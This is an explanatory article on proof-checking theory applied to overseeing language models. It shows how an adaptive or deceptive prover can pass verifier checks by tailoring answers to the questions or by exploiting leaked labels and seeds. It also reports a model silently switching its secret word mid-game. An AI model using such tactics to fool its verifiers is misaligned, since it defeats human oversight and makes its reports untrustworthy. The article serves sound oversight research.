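# Fixed proofs and AI provers that answer on the fly

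## What it means for a proof to be fixed before the questions

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a mathematical proof written so that a reader can test it by checking a few randomly chosen places. If the claim is false, those places will expose an error with a fixed probability, however the author wrote the proof. Computer scientists developed the idea around 1990, while studying how a small, reliable computer could check the work of a powerful, unreliable one. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, imagined a single reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers. People who want to check language models are now interested in the same theory, because a model can produce work that no human has time to read through. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat the AI model as the powerful, untrusted party and a human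 as the weak party who checks its work.

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a fixed text, so its tenth line is the same whichever other lines the reader looks at. A language model that answers questions about a proof may instead change its answer to one question based on the other questions. Whether the PCP guarantee holds for such a model depends on exactly what the guarantee requires of the text.

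### The PCP theorem

The verifier asks a few questions, checks the answers against a rule, and accepts or rejects the claim. It can toss coins, and its running time is limited. The prover answers the questions. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, and the theory usually puts no limit on the prover's computing power. A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated probability, whatever the prover does within the rules.

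In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser give the standard definition of a PCP, which they credit to Arora and Safra. The verifier tosses at most r coins and reads at most q bits of the proof. If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept for every outcome of the coin tosses. If the claim is false, no proof makes it accept with probability greater than 1/2. A position is a place in the proof that the verifier may read.

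The PCP theorem concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length n. As Gur, O'Connor and Spooner (2024) state the theorem in *A Zero-Knowledge PCP Theorem*, for any problem in NP there is a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, however large n is, and using a number of random bits proportional to log n.

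The proof can be short because the verifier tosses only logarithmically many coins. Tossing c log n coins has at most n^c possible outcomes, and the verifier reads a constant number of positions for each, so the proof needs only polynomially many positions. Repeating the check twenty times with fresh coins reduces the error from 1/2 to below one in a million, and the number of positions read is still constant.

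Ordinary proofs do not behave this way. A proof of ten thousand lines may have an error in only one of them, and a reader who samples twenty lines will miss it 998 times out of 1,000. A PCP avoids this problem by encoding the proof. As Gur and colleagues describe it, the encoding spreads global information throughout the proof, so a false claim makes a large share of the possible checks fail instead of just one. The encoding also makes the proof longer and unpleasant for mathematicians to read.

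### Specified before the protocol begins

In the definition of a PCP, the proof is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. Fortnow and colleagues explain this order using an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. They write that a prover that has to set all of its possible responses before it meets the verifier amounts to an oracle, which "must be fully specified before the protocol begins". In an interactive protocol, by contrast, the prover can base its later answers on what came earlier.

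Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, express the same condition as a property of functions. An oracle is a fixed function, so its answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries. A *fixed oracle* is a source whose answer at each position is set before anyone asks a question and depends only on that position. An *adaptive prover* can give an answer that depends on the other questions in the same check.

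The difference shows up in the order of two operations. Write r for the outcome of the verifier's coins. The best that a fixed oracle can achieve on a false claim is

max over all proofs π of Pr over r [ the verifier accepts π on coins r ],

while the best that a prover with a view of the whole check can achieve is

Pr over r [ some set of answers exists that the verifier accepts on coins r ].

The first expression uses the same set of answers for every outcome of the coins, while the second allows a different set for each outcome. The second value is never smaller than the first, and it is often 1. The PCP theorem bounds the first value above by 1/2 but does not bound the second.

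### The triangle test

A small example shows the gap. A prover claims that a triangle with corners A, B and C has a two-colouring, which means each corner can be painted red or blue so that no edge joins two corners of the same colour. The claim is false because two of the three corners must share a colour, and every pair of corners is joined by an edge. The verifier checks only one edge, chosen at random. It asks for the colours of the edge's two ends and accepts if they differ.

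A fixed oracle must use one of eight colourings. Two of them give every corner the same colour and pass on no edge. In each of the other six, one corner differs from the other two, so two edges pass and the third fails. The best fixed colouring therefore passes with probability 2/3. Choosing the colouring at random before the questions does not improve on this, because the probability of passing is then an average of the eight values, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

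With k independent checks, each on a freshly chosen edge, the probability of passing them all is at most (2/3)^k. This bound is 4/9 for two checks, which is below the 1/2 in the definition of a PCP. It is about 1.7 per cent for ten checks and about 0.03 per cent for twenty. The bound still holds if the prover recolours the triangle between checks, as long as it fixes the colours for each check before it learns anything about the edge. Its chance of passing that check is then at most 2/3, whatever happened before.

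Now suppose the prover hears both questions before it answers. Asked about A and B, it replies "red" and "blue". Asked about B and C, it again replies "red" and "blue". It passes on every edge, so its chance of acceptance after twenty checks is still 1. The verifier gains nothing by withholding the second question until it has the first answer, as long as the same prover answers both and remembers its first answer. The prover can name either colour for the first corner and then the opposite colour for the second.

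A verifier could try to catch such a prover by recording its answers and comparing them across checks. This works on a triangle, because once the verifier has asked about all three edges, the answers must either give some corner two colours or give both ends of some edge the same colour. But by then the verifier has read the entire proof, which a PCP is designed to avoid. In a proof with a million positions, a hundred random reads have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting any position twice, so the verifier will almost always have no repeated answers to compare.

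A square illustrates completeness. The claim is true for a square, so an honest prover can paint the corners alternately red and blue, and all four edges will always pass.

A fixed colouring is harder to catch on a longer odd cycle. Physicists study a related test called the odd-cycle game, in which two cooperating players try to convince a referee that a cycle with an odd number of corners has a two-colouring. According to *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (2024), the best classical strategy is to agree on one colouring beforehand, which wins every query except the one edge whose ends share a colour. The triangle test also has a single bad edge, but its winning probabilities differ because it uses one oracle instead of two players. In the one-oracle version, the best fixed colouring of an odd cycle with n corners passes with probability 1 − 1/n: 2/3 for the triangle,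 4/5 for five corners and 6/7 for seven. On a cycle of 1,001 corners, the verifier would need about 700 checks for an even chance of finding the bad edge. The encoding in a PCP avoids this problem. By the PCP theorem, a false claim in NP can always be put in a form in which the share of bad checks stays large, as it is in the triangle, however long the proof grows.

### Three things that "tailoring" can mean

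The statement that a fixed proof cannot tailor its answers to the questions covers three kinds of dependence, and one of them is harmless.

Every proof gives different answers at different positions, so a colouring that paints A red and B blue answers questions about A and B differently. The bound of 2/3 already allows for this, and for whatever the position reveals about the verifier's choice. A prover asked about A knows that the verifier did not pick edge BC, but it cannot tell whether the verifier picked AB or CA, so it must use the same colour for A in both cases. The test works only because each corner lies on more than one edge.

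The proof also doesn't need to be written down. The 1991 paper on checking computations considers a prover that saves space by handing over a program that computes the i-th bit of the proof from i on request. If the program's output depends only on i, the verifier can treat it exactly like a written text. "Fixed" thus describes the function from positions to answers, regardless of when each value is computed. This matters for language models, which compute their answers only when asked.

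**Dependence on the other questions of the check.** The same passage adds that such a program "could then cheat by being adaptive", letting its responses depend on the checker's earlier questions. The triangle shows that this completely defeats the test. The paper's remedy is to ask a separately run copy of the program one of the questions, chosen at random, and reject if the answers differ.

The word "adaptive" causes some confusion because the literature applies it to both the verifier and the prover. Gur and colleagues call a verifier adaptive when it makes several rounds of queries to the proof, and Chen and colleagues use the word for computations in which one oracle query may depend on the answers to others. "Sequential queries" is a less ambiguous name for this. Sequential queries to a fixed oracle do not threaten soundness, provided that the analysis of the test covers them, because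 the proof stays the same even if the verifier chooses its second position after reading the first. The problem arises only when the answer at one position can depend on the verifier's other questions.

A prover that has no memory and sees only one question at a time can still give inconsistent answers if the question reveals which edge is being checked. Suppose each question names the edge, as in "for the check of edge BC: what colour is B?" The prover can prepare a table with six entries: A red and B blue for edge AB, B red and C blue for edge BC, and C red and A blue for edge CA. Each answer depends only on the wording of the question, and the prover passes every time, even though the table gives each vertex two different colours.

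The table is fixed, but it depends on the label as well as the position, so it has six addresses where the triangle has three corners. In effect the prover has coloured a different drawing, three separate edges with no corner in common, and that drawing does have a two-colouring. The verifier has checked a true claim about the wrong object. Soundness therefore requires answers to depend on the position and on nothing else that varies with the check, which is a stronger condition than being repeatable.

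To cheat, a prover needs only one bit of context, far less than the name of the edge. If it can tell whether a question is the first or the second of its check, it can answer "red" to every first question and "blue" to every second, and it will always pass. That bit might come from a number in the message, a habitual phrase, or the clock. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* rules out these channels in its formal model. The verifier's coins are private, and the provers receive only the messages that the verifier computes from those coins and the conversation so far. The paper notes that one might naturally suspect the timing of messages of conveying information, and it explicitly excludes this. It adds that the exclusion is unnecessary if the protocol fixes the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance, using only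 the length of the input.

The definition rules out leaks, but a real system may still leak some of the verifier's questions to the prover. Suppose the prover learns which edge is being tested in a fraction p of the checks, independently of the edge. Its probability of passing a check is then at most p + (1 − p)·2/3, or 2/3 + p/3. At p = 0.1 this is 0.7, and a false claim survives twenty checks about 0.08 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent without leaks. The verifier can make up for occasional leaks with some extra checks, but if p is 1 the prover can pass every check, so adding more doesn't help.

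### What the assumption buys

Adaptive provers invalidate tests like the one on the triangle, but another family of protocols is sound against them. A clear example, from the two-prover paper by Babai and colleagues, is a protocol that verifies the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones.

The values of the polynomial h(x, y) = x + y at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 5. The verifier asks for the one-variable function g(x) = h(x, 0) + h(x, 1). The true answer is 2x + 1, but then g(0) + g(1) would be 4, contradicting the claim. So the prover has to send a false function whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, say 3x + 1. The verifier then picks a random whole number from 0 to 99, say 7. The false function gives 22 there and the true one gives 15, so the prover must now defend the false claim that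 h(7, 0) + h(7, 1) = 22. It sends 2y + 10 as h(7, y), which adds up correctly. The verifier picks another random number, say 40, where 2y + 10 equals 90. No sum remains, so the verifier can compute h(7, 40) itself, and it rejects the claim because the result is 47, not 90.

The prover escapes detection only if a random number falls where its false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover has at most a one in a hundred chance of escaping in each round, and at most two in a hundred over both rounds. In general, if the polynomial has m variables with degree at most d in each, and the random numbers are drawn from a set of size |I|, the prover escapes with probability at most dm/|I|. The sum has 2^m terms, but the verifier needs only m rounds to check it.

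This prover can use everything in the conversation so far, but it gains nothing by doing so because it doesn't know the next random number. If it had known that 7 was coming, it could have sent a line that adds up to 5 and agrees with the true one at 7, and the lie would have gone undetected. A single-prover protocol therefore needs the prover to be ignorant only of later questions, while a PCP test also requires it to answer as if it had forgotten the earlier ones.

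With one adaptive prover, a verifier can check only problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n and no limit on time. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind, and earlier work had shown that no problem outside it does. With a fixed oracle, a verifier can check every problem in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in time 2^p(n), for some polynomial p. Babai and colleagues proved this for protocols with two separated provers, which earlier work had shown to be equivalent to a fixed oracle. They remark that the "seemingly slight difference" between a fixed function and an adaptive prover accounts for the apparently huge increase in power.

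This small change matters so much because it makes the branches of the conversation depend on each other. To find out how well an adaptive prover can do, a computer can walk through the tree of possible conversations, choosing the best reply at each turn and reusing its memory from branch to branch. Polynomial memory is enough because a choice on one branch doesn't affect the others. With a fixed oracle, choices on different branches can affect each other, as edges AB and CA do when both need the same colour for A, so the computer has to deal with the oracle's answers as a whole table. In Fortnow and colleagues' argument for the upper limit, a machine guesses the oracle's answer to every question of length up to n^k, which makes 2^(n^k + 1) − 1 entries, and then tries every outcome of the verifier's coins. The dependence between branches makes the table hard to search, and it also constrains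 a lying oracle, which must give the same answer to a question on every branch where it comes up.

NEXP contains PSPACE. Nobody has proved that it is larger, though Fortnow and colleagues report that most theoretical computer scientists believe it is. NEXP is known to contain problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time verifier with a fixed oracle can check answers that it could never have found. These proofs are exponentially long, so nobody could write one out for an input of interesting size. The verifier would have to get the few positions it reads from something that computes them on request, which makes adaptive answers possible.

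For language models, the practical benefit of fixed proofs lies more in efficiency than in the gap between the two classes. Guan and colleagues point out that neither the PSPACE characterisation for one prover nor the NEXP characterisation for several carries over to computations that consult an arbitrary black box, which for them includes human judgement. The efficient proof systems now in use still depend on fixed strings. According to Guan and colleagues, most start from protocols in which the prover sends long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each, because such protocols allow very fast provers and verifiers.

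Chen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when adapting such a protocol to AI oversight. Their verifier needs a few entries from a long record of queries to a black box, such as a human judge, and the answers. The classical theory assumes that this record is "written down in advance", but their verifier has to ask the AI model for the entries, and the model might lie. Guan and colleagues warn that if the verifier simply requests the bits it wants, the prover can lie by making its answer to the second request depend on the first.

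## Twenty questions with a language model in one conversation

A chat program stores the conversation outside the model and sends all of it back with each new message, so the second question reaches the model together with the first question and its answer. The model computes its reply from this text, which is made up of tokens (words or pieces of words). Shkolnikov explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that the tokens so far determine the model's internal state, as long as its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. That state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule, often with some randomness, picks one.

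A language model that answers every question in one conversation is an adaptive prover. In the triangle test, its first answer is in its context when it gives the second, so it can always name the opposite colour. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because keeping each answer consistent with the last is normal good behaviour in a conversation.

### An object that nobody chose

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a game of twenty questions with a language model in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A fair human player picks the object first. A model told to think of an object need not pick one, because it can make up answers that agree with its earlier ones. At any point in the game, many objects still fit, and each answer rules some out. If the guesser gives up, the model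 names one of the remaining objects.

Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that the guesser can use a "regenerate" button to show that the model hasn't settled on an object. The guesser asks what the object is, then regenerates the answer. A player with an object in mind would name it both times, but the model will sometimes name a different one that fits the earlier answers equally well.

Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned the idea into a ten-question game for physics classes. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but nothing fixes which one. In the worked example, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player learns that the object is man-made and then asks whether it is relatively small. Repeating that question sixteen times after the same history gave fourteen yeses and two noes. The original game, where the answer was "yes", ended at a lamp,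 and a second game that continued from a "no" ended at a car. This is a single classroom demonstration, and "relatively small" is vague enough that someone thinking of a lamp might waver. The model's explanations are better evidence that it had no fixed object in mind, because in one run it described the object as compact enough to carry and in another as typically too large.

At temperature zero, however, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so regenerating should give the same object every time. That wouldn't reveal that the model could have named another object if the earlier questions had been different.

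### The branching test

A stronger test is to copy the conversation at some point and ask a different question in each copy, so that no copy contains the questions asked in the others. If the model chose an object before the copying and answers honestly, that object will fit all the answers. If the model is fitting its answers to each history, the copies can contradict each other even if each is consistent. On the triangle, a tester could ask about A and B in one copy and about B and C in another. A model that answers "red, blue" in both has given B two colours. The remedy in the 1991 paper on checking computations relies on the same comparison.

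In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this test to 17 models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After the model acknowledged this, they asked whether it was thinking of a particular number. They asked about only one number per conversation and ran 200 conversations for each number. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" to each of the ten numbers must add up to 1, however it chose the number. The sum was 0 for GPT-4.1 and two of the three versions of GPT-4o, which means they denied every number. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also had sums below 1, with 0.03 for o4-mini, 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

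A few models came close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, but this is only weak evidence that they had chosen a number. A model that answers "yes" to each number with probability 1/10, independently in each copy, also has a sum of 1, yet it would answer "yes" exactly once over ten copies only about 39 per cent of the time. The third version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. An honest player with a chosen number could not produce those last two scores.

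Huang and colleagues also ran long games in a single conversation, with up to 250 questions comparing the secret object with others by properties such as weight and length. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of 200 games, and GPT-4o mini in none. They attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, so the contradictions come partly from ordinary mistakes of comparison.

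### What a model can hold without a private record

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot keep a secret of this kind. Suppose the model is hosting Hangman and has shown six blanks for a word that could be "planet" or "puzzle". The player asks whether the word contains an A. The model must say yes with probability 1 if the word is "planet" and probability 0 if it is "puzzle", but the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is also the same.

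The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same opening. It doesn't apply to a model that plays "planet" in every game, because that model can work out the same word again at every turn. Such a habit would be enough for a proof, since a fixed oracle can use the same colouring every time. Models do have such habits. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, revealed "planet" more often than any other word, but the habit was too weak to keep its answers consistent.

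To measure consistency, Baldelli and colleagues copied each game after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidate words, including the revealed one, all of which fitted the game so far. For each candidate, they asked whether it was the secret word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness and answered a trainee doctor's questions. All four models tested were reasoning models, and the experimenters either deleted their reasoning after each turn or kept it in the model's private input. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

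| Game and condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hangman, reasoning deleted | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning deleted | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |

With its reasoning deleted, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, while the 20B version typically denied all of them. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, didn't help because the secret word had never appeared in the conversation. A short private note, rewritten by a separate step after each turn, raised the Hangman scores to between 76 and 100 per cent. But a private record does not guarantee consistency, since Qwen3 32B scored 16 per cent in the diagnosis game even when its reasoning was kept.

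Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model that has no such record. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly choose one of ten listed numbers. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked, in the copy only, which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns at temperature zero. Turning on reasoning raised the rate from 38 to 54 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and lowered it from 100 to 71 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude's reasoning mode did not allow temperature zero. Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as drift in an internal belief.

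Shkolnikov replies that there was no choice to drift away from. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could hold a choice of its own. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and the drift almost vanished.

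Identical states cannot hold different choices, but they could all hold the same one. The spread of the later answers is evidence against this, but it comes from only two models. The dispute matters little for a verifier, since the answer can change with the questions asked in between on both accounts. It matters more for the remedy. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its answers stable, which cut the changes from 37 to 14 per cent of turns, but 95 per cent of games still had at least one change. Putting the choice into the model's input worked far better in Shkolnikov's experiment.

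### Words that models settle in advance

Models sometimes decide part of a text before writing it. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets, where the end of the first line limits how the second can end. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers altered the internal features that represent a rhyme, and Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme.

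Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information present in a model from information the model uses. They gave models a first line ending in a word such as "fright". In the larger models, a simple classifier could often predict the second line's rhyming word from the internal state at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. When they replaced this state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, which took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. In ordinary prose, the classifier predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

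A state like the one in Gemma could in principle hold the secret object in a game of twenty questions. If later answers always relied on it, the model would behave like a fixed oracle, because every copy of the conversation would start from the same state. But in a couplet, the visible first line greatly limits the possible rhymes, and nobody asks the model new questions before it reaches the rhyme. In the games above, the model must keep to one of many possible objects while the questions continue, and the branching results show that it usually fails without a record.

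### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden monologue could supply the record. Reasoning models produce one, but it helps only if the model receives it again on the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues, citing OpenAI and Hugging Face documentation they consulted in autumn 2025, report that standard chat interfaces discarded it. That November, they also saw Google's Gemini 3 change its secret word during a game of Hangman. In the first turn, the summary of its reasoning gave the word as "GALAXY". When the player asked for an A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model answered that there was no A. The player saw only six blanks and an answer consistent with them. Each provider decides how its service handles old reasoning and can change that policy, so a verifier needs to check the service it is using.

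Keeping the reasoning helps completeness more than soundness. A square has two correct colourings. If an honest model picks one at random in each copy of the conversation, the two ends of an edge will differ only half the time, and the verifier will often reject a true claim. The model can avoid this by keeping a private note of its chosen colouring. A dishonest model defending the triangle can keep a note too, but it can ignore the note once it has seen the verifier's questions, and the verifier could not tell. When the player challenged Gemini, it suggested a way round this. At the start, it could print a code computed from the word, so that the player could check the word at the end.

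### Questioning an earlier copy

People can also change their answers to suit the question. In 2019 a team at OpenAI studied debates in which two human experts, standing in for future AI systems, argued before a less knowledgeable judge, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The dishonest debater could often avoid being caught by using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning after hearing the challenge.

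Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater argues that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the second count, the debater says that "between" includes both ends, so 5 and 7 both qualify. If the opponent objects that the argument counts 5 twice, the debater says that the second range starts just above 5. Each reply sounds reasonable, but no single meaning of "between" makes the whole argument work.

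To fix this, the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit the attack. The opponent can then quote its answer to the judge. In the team's example, the debater answers that the range covers numbers above 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim of two primes is false.

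Human debaters could only imitate this arrangement, but it is easy with a language model. The opponent cuts the transcript before the challenge and asks the question there, as in the branching test. An honest model that never settled on a meaning can still fail this check, because random sampling alone may lead two copies to give different answers. The earlier copy has seen everything before the cut, so a verifier that wants to hide all its other questions must cut the transcript before the first of them.

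## Fresh calls to a frozen model

A verifier can ask a language model each question in a new context that contains only the claim, some instructions and one position in the proof. A call to a model is *stateless* if its output depends only on the frozen weights, the prompt and the random seed (the number that determines the random draws), so that no earlier or parallel call affects it. If every call is stateless and the prompts differ only in the position they name, the answers form a fixed oracle. The PCP guarantee then holds even if someone has trained the model to deceive.

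Researchers studied provers that lose all memory of the conversation after each question before language models existed. *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers* (Kilian and Rubinfeld, 1992) cites earlier results showing that a verifier can check exactly the same problems with such a prover as with one whose answers follow functions fixed in advance.

### Why forgetting is enough

The proof takes only a few lines. Let w be the model's weights, T(i) the prompt that asks for position i, and F the computation that turns weights and a prompt into an answer at temperature zero. Define

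π(i) = F(w, T(i)).

The verifier's coins do not appear in this formula, so someone with enough time could write out π(1), π(2) and so on before the verifier tosses any coins. Whatever the outcome of the tosses, the verifier accepts the model exactly when it would accept the written text π. If the claim is false, no text makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/2, so the model cannot either.

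The proof holds for any w. The model may know that the claim is false, understand the test and aim to pass it, but this can only affect which text π it produces. PCP soundness already covers every possible text, including the one most likely to pass. On the triangle, the model therefore passes each check with probability at most 2/3, the same bound as for a written colouring.

The weights and the prompt wording must be fixed before the verifier tosses its coins, and the coins must be unpredictable. If the verifier takes its questions from a published list, they are predictable, and the developer may have trained the model on them. For example, if the verifier always checks edge AB, a model that paints A red and B blue will always pass.

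The prompt can still be long and may include the whole drawing, or even a complete solution that the model wrote earlier, as long as the text is the same for every position and was final before the coin tosses. On the square, an honest model must use the same correct colouring in every call. It can do this by following a convention, such as always painting A red, or by reading the colouring from the prompt. A pasted colouring doesn't help a dishonest model defending the triangle, since that colouring also has a bad edge.

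### Random answers

Most services choose tokens partly at random. Imagine drawing a seed for every position in advance and calling the whole list s. The answers then form a fixed text π_s, and the probability that the verifier accepts is the average over s of

Pr over r [ the verifier accepts π_s on coins r ].

The probability that the verifier accepts a randomly sampled model is an average of its probabilities of accepting fixed oracles, provided that the seeds are independent of the verifier's coins and the verifier queries each position only once per check. For a false claim, each of those probabilities is at most 1/2, so the average is too.

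A drawing with a single corner joined to itself shows why the second condition matters. It has no two-colouring, because the corner would need a different colour from itself, so a fixed oracle always fails the test. But if the verifier asks for the corner's colour twice and the model picks red or blue at random each time, the answers differ half the time and the model passes. The verifier can prevent this by saving the first answer and reusing it.

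The seeds can also leak a question's position in the check. Suppose the verifier sends seed 1 with the first question of each check and seed 2 with the second. A model that gives red and blue equal probability may always produce red with seed 1 and blue with seed 2. These answers pass on every edge of the triangle. Using one seed for every call avoids the leak, because the seed is then part of the fixed function.

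Randomness harms completeness more. If an honest model has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each answer wrong, the probability that 300 answers are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A verifier that accepts only when every answer is correct will therefore reject most true claims that need 300 answers.

One remedy is to ask each question five times in separate calls and take the majority answer. An error then requires at least three wrong answers out of five, and the probability that all 300 majorities are right rises to about 99.7 per cent. This preserves soundness, because the distribution of the majority answer still depends only on the position. But repetition only removes random errors. If the model makes the same mistake on a question every time, the majority will be wrong too.

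The verifier can also tolerate some failures. On a square, an honest model with a 1 per cent error rate passes about 98 per cent of edge checks. On a triangle, no stateless model can pass more than two-thirds on average. If the verifier runs 100 checks and accepts when at least 85 pass, it almost never rejects the honest model and accepts the false claim less than once in 5,000 attempts.

### When the prompt names the edge

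Questions in ordinary language usually come with some context, so a verifier might write, "A and B are adjacent. What colour is A?" A model with no memory can answer every such question by calling the alphabetically first corner in the prompt red and the other blue. The two ends of an edge then always get different colours, so the model passes every check on the triangle.

The rule replaces the earlier six-entry table, and it would also pass on a drawing with a thousand corners, each joined to all the others. The model doesn't need to be deceptive, since every answer is a sensible reply to its prompt. A PCP requires answers that depend only on the positions queried, and statelessness doesn't guarantee this because the answers can still depend on anything else in the prompt.

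The verifier has carried the missing information from one call to the other. Crépeau and Yang (2018), in *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*, make a similar point about protocols with several provers, using what they call a "Ridiculous Protocol". The verifier sends a random string to the first prover, passes that prover's reply to the second, and accepts if the second can name the original string. The provers succeed because the first returns the string and the verifier delivers it to the second. Someone who reasoned naively that the provers cannot communicate would wrongly conclude that they will almost certainly fail.

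Crépeau and Yang discuss a safeguard from earlier work, an isolation rule under which the verifier bases its messages to a group of provers only on what that group has sent. The analogous rule for separate calls to a model forbids prompts such as "You said that A is red. What colour is B?" A PCP test that allows sequential queries can be slightly less strict, as long as each prompt names only the position being queried.

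The simplest repair to the triangle prompt is to include everything about a corner that stays the same from check to check: "A is joined to B and C. What colour is A?" The verifier uses this prompt for both AB and CA, which restores the bound of 2/3. For a longer document, it could paste the whole text into every prompt and ask about one passage at a time. Each prompt then takes more compute, and some questions are hard to split by passage. "Does the figure on page 40 agree with the total on page 3?" reveals both positions, but the verifier can ask for the two numbers in separate calls and compare them itself.

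If the verifier can't avoid naming the edge, it can also check whether a corner keeps its colour when the prompt names a different edge. Half the time, it prompts for the colours of both ends of a random edge and requires them to differ. The other half, it prompts for the colour of a random corner twice, once with each of its edges, and requires the same colour. Both checks use the same six prompts, so a stateless model's answer to a prompt cannot depend on which check is being run.

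No set of six answers can satisfy all six requirements. They form a ring: A and B must differ on edge AB, B must have the same colour on AB and BC, B and C must differ on BC, and so on back to A. Going round the ring changes the colour three times, so A would end with the opposite colour from the one it started with. At least one of the six checks must fail, so the model passes with probability at most 5/6. The alphabetical rule reaches 5/6 because it fails only when the verifier compares the two colours of B. The model can now pass twenty checks on the false claim at most 2.6 per cent of the time, so the verifier needs about 45 checks to match the 0.03 per cent of the unlabelled test.

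### The same prompt at temperature zero

At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

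The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. Usually this has no visible effect, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, the different order can change which one scores higher.

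Thinking Machines Lab argued that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, which many people had blamed for differences between answers, plays no part in how a language model usually computes them, because the same batch gives the same result every time. When its researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

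For soundness, the load from other customers is another random draw independent of the verifier's coins, so the averaging argument covers it. But the verifier's own questions also add to the load, and sending several at once raises the separate problem of channels between the calls.

An honest model is most likely to answer inconsistently when its probabilities are split between options. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, batch sizes and types of processor, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model is equally likely to choose either of the two colourings of a square, its probabilities for the first corner's colour fall in that middle range. Including "A is red" in the prompt should move them out of the range and make the model's answers much more stable.

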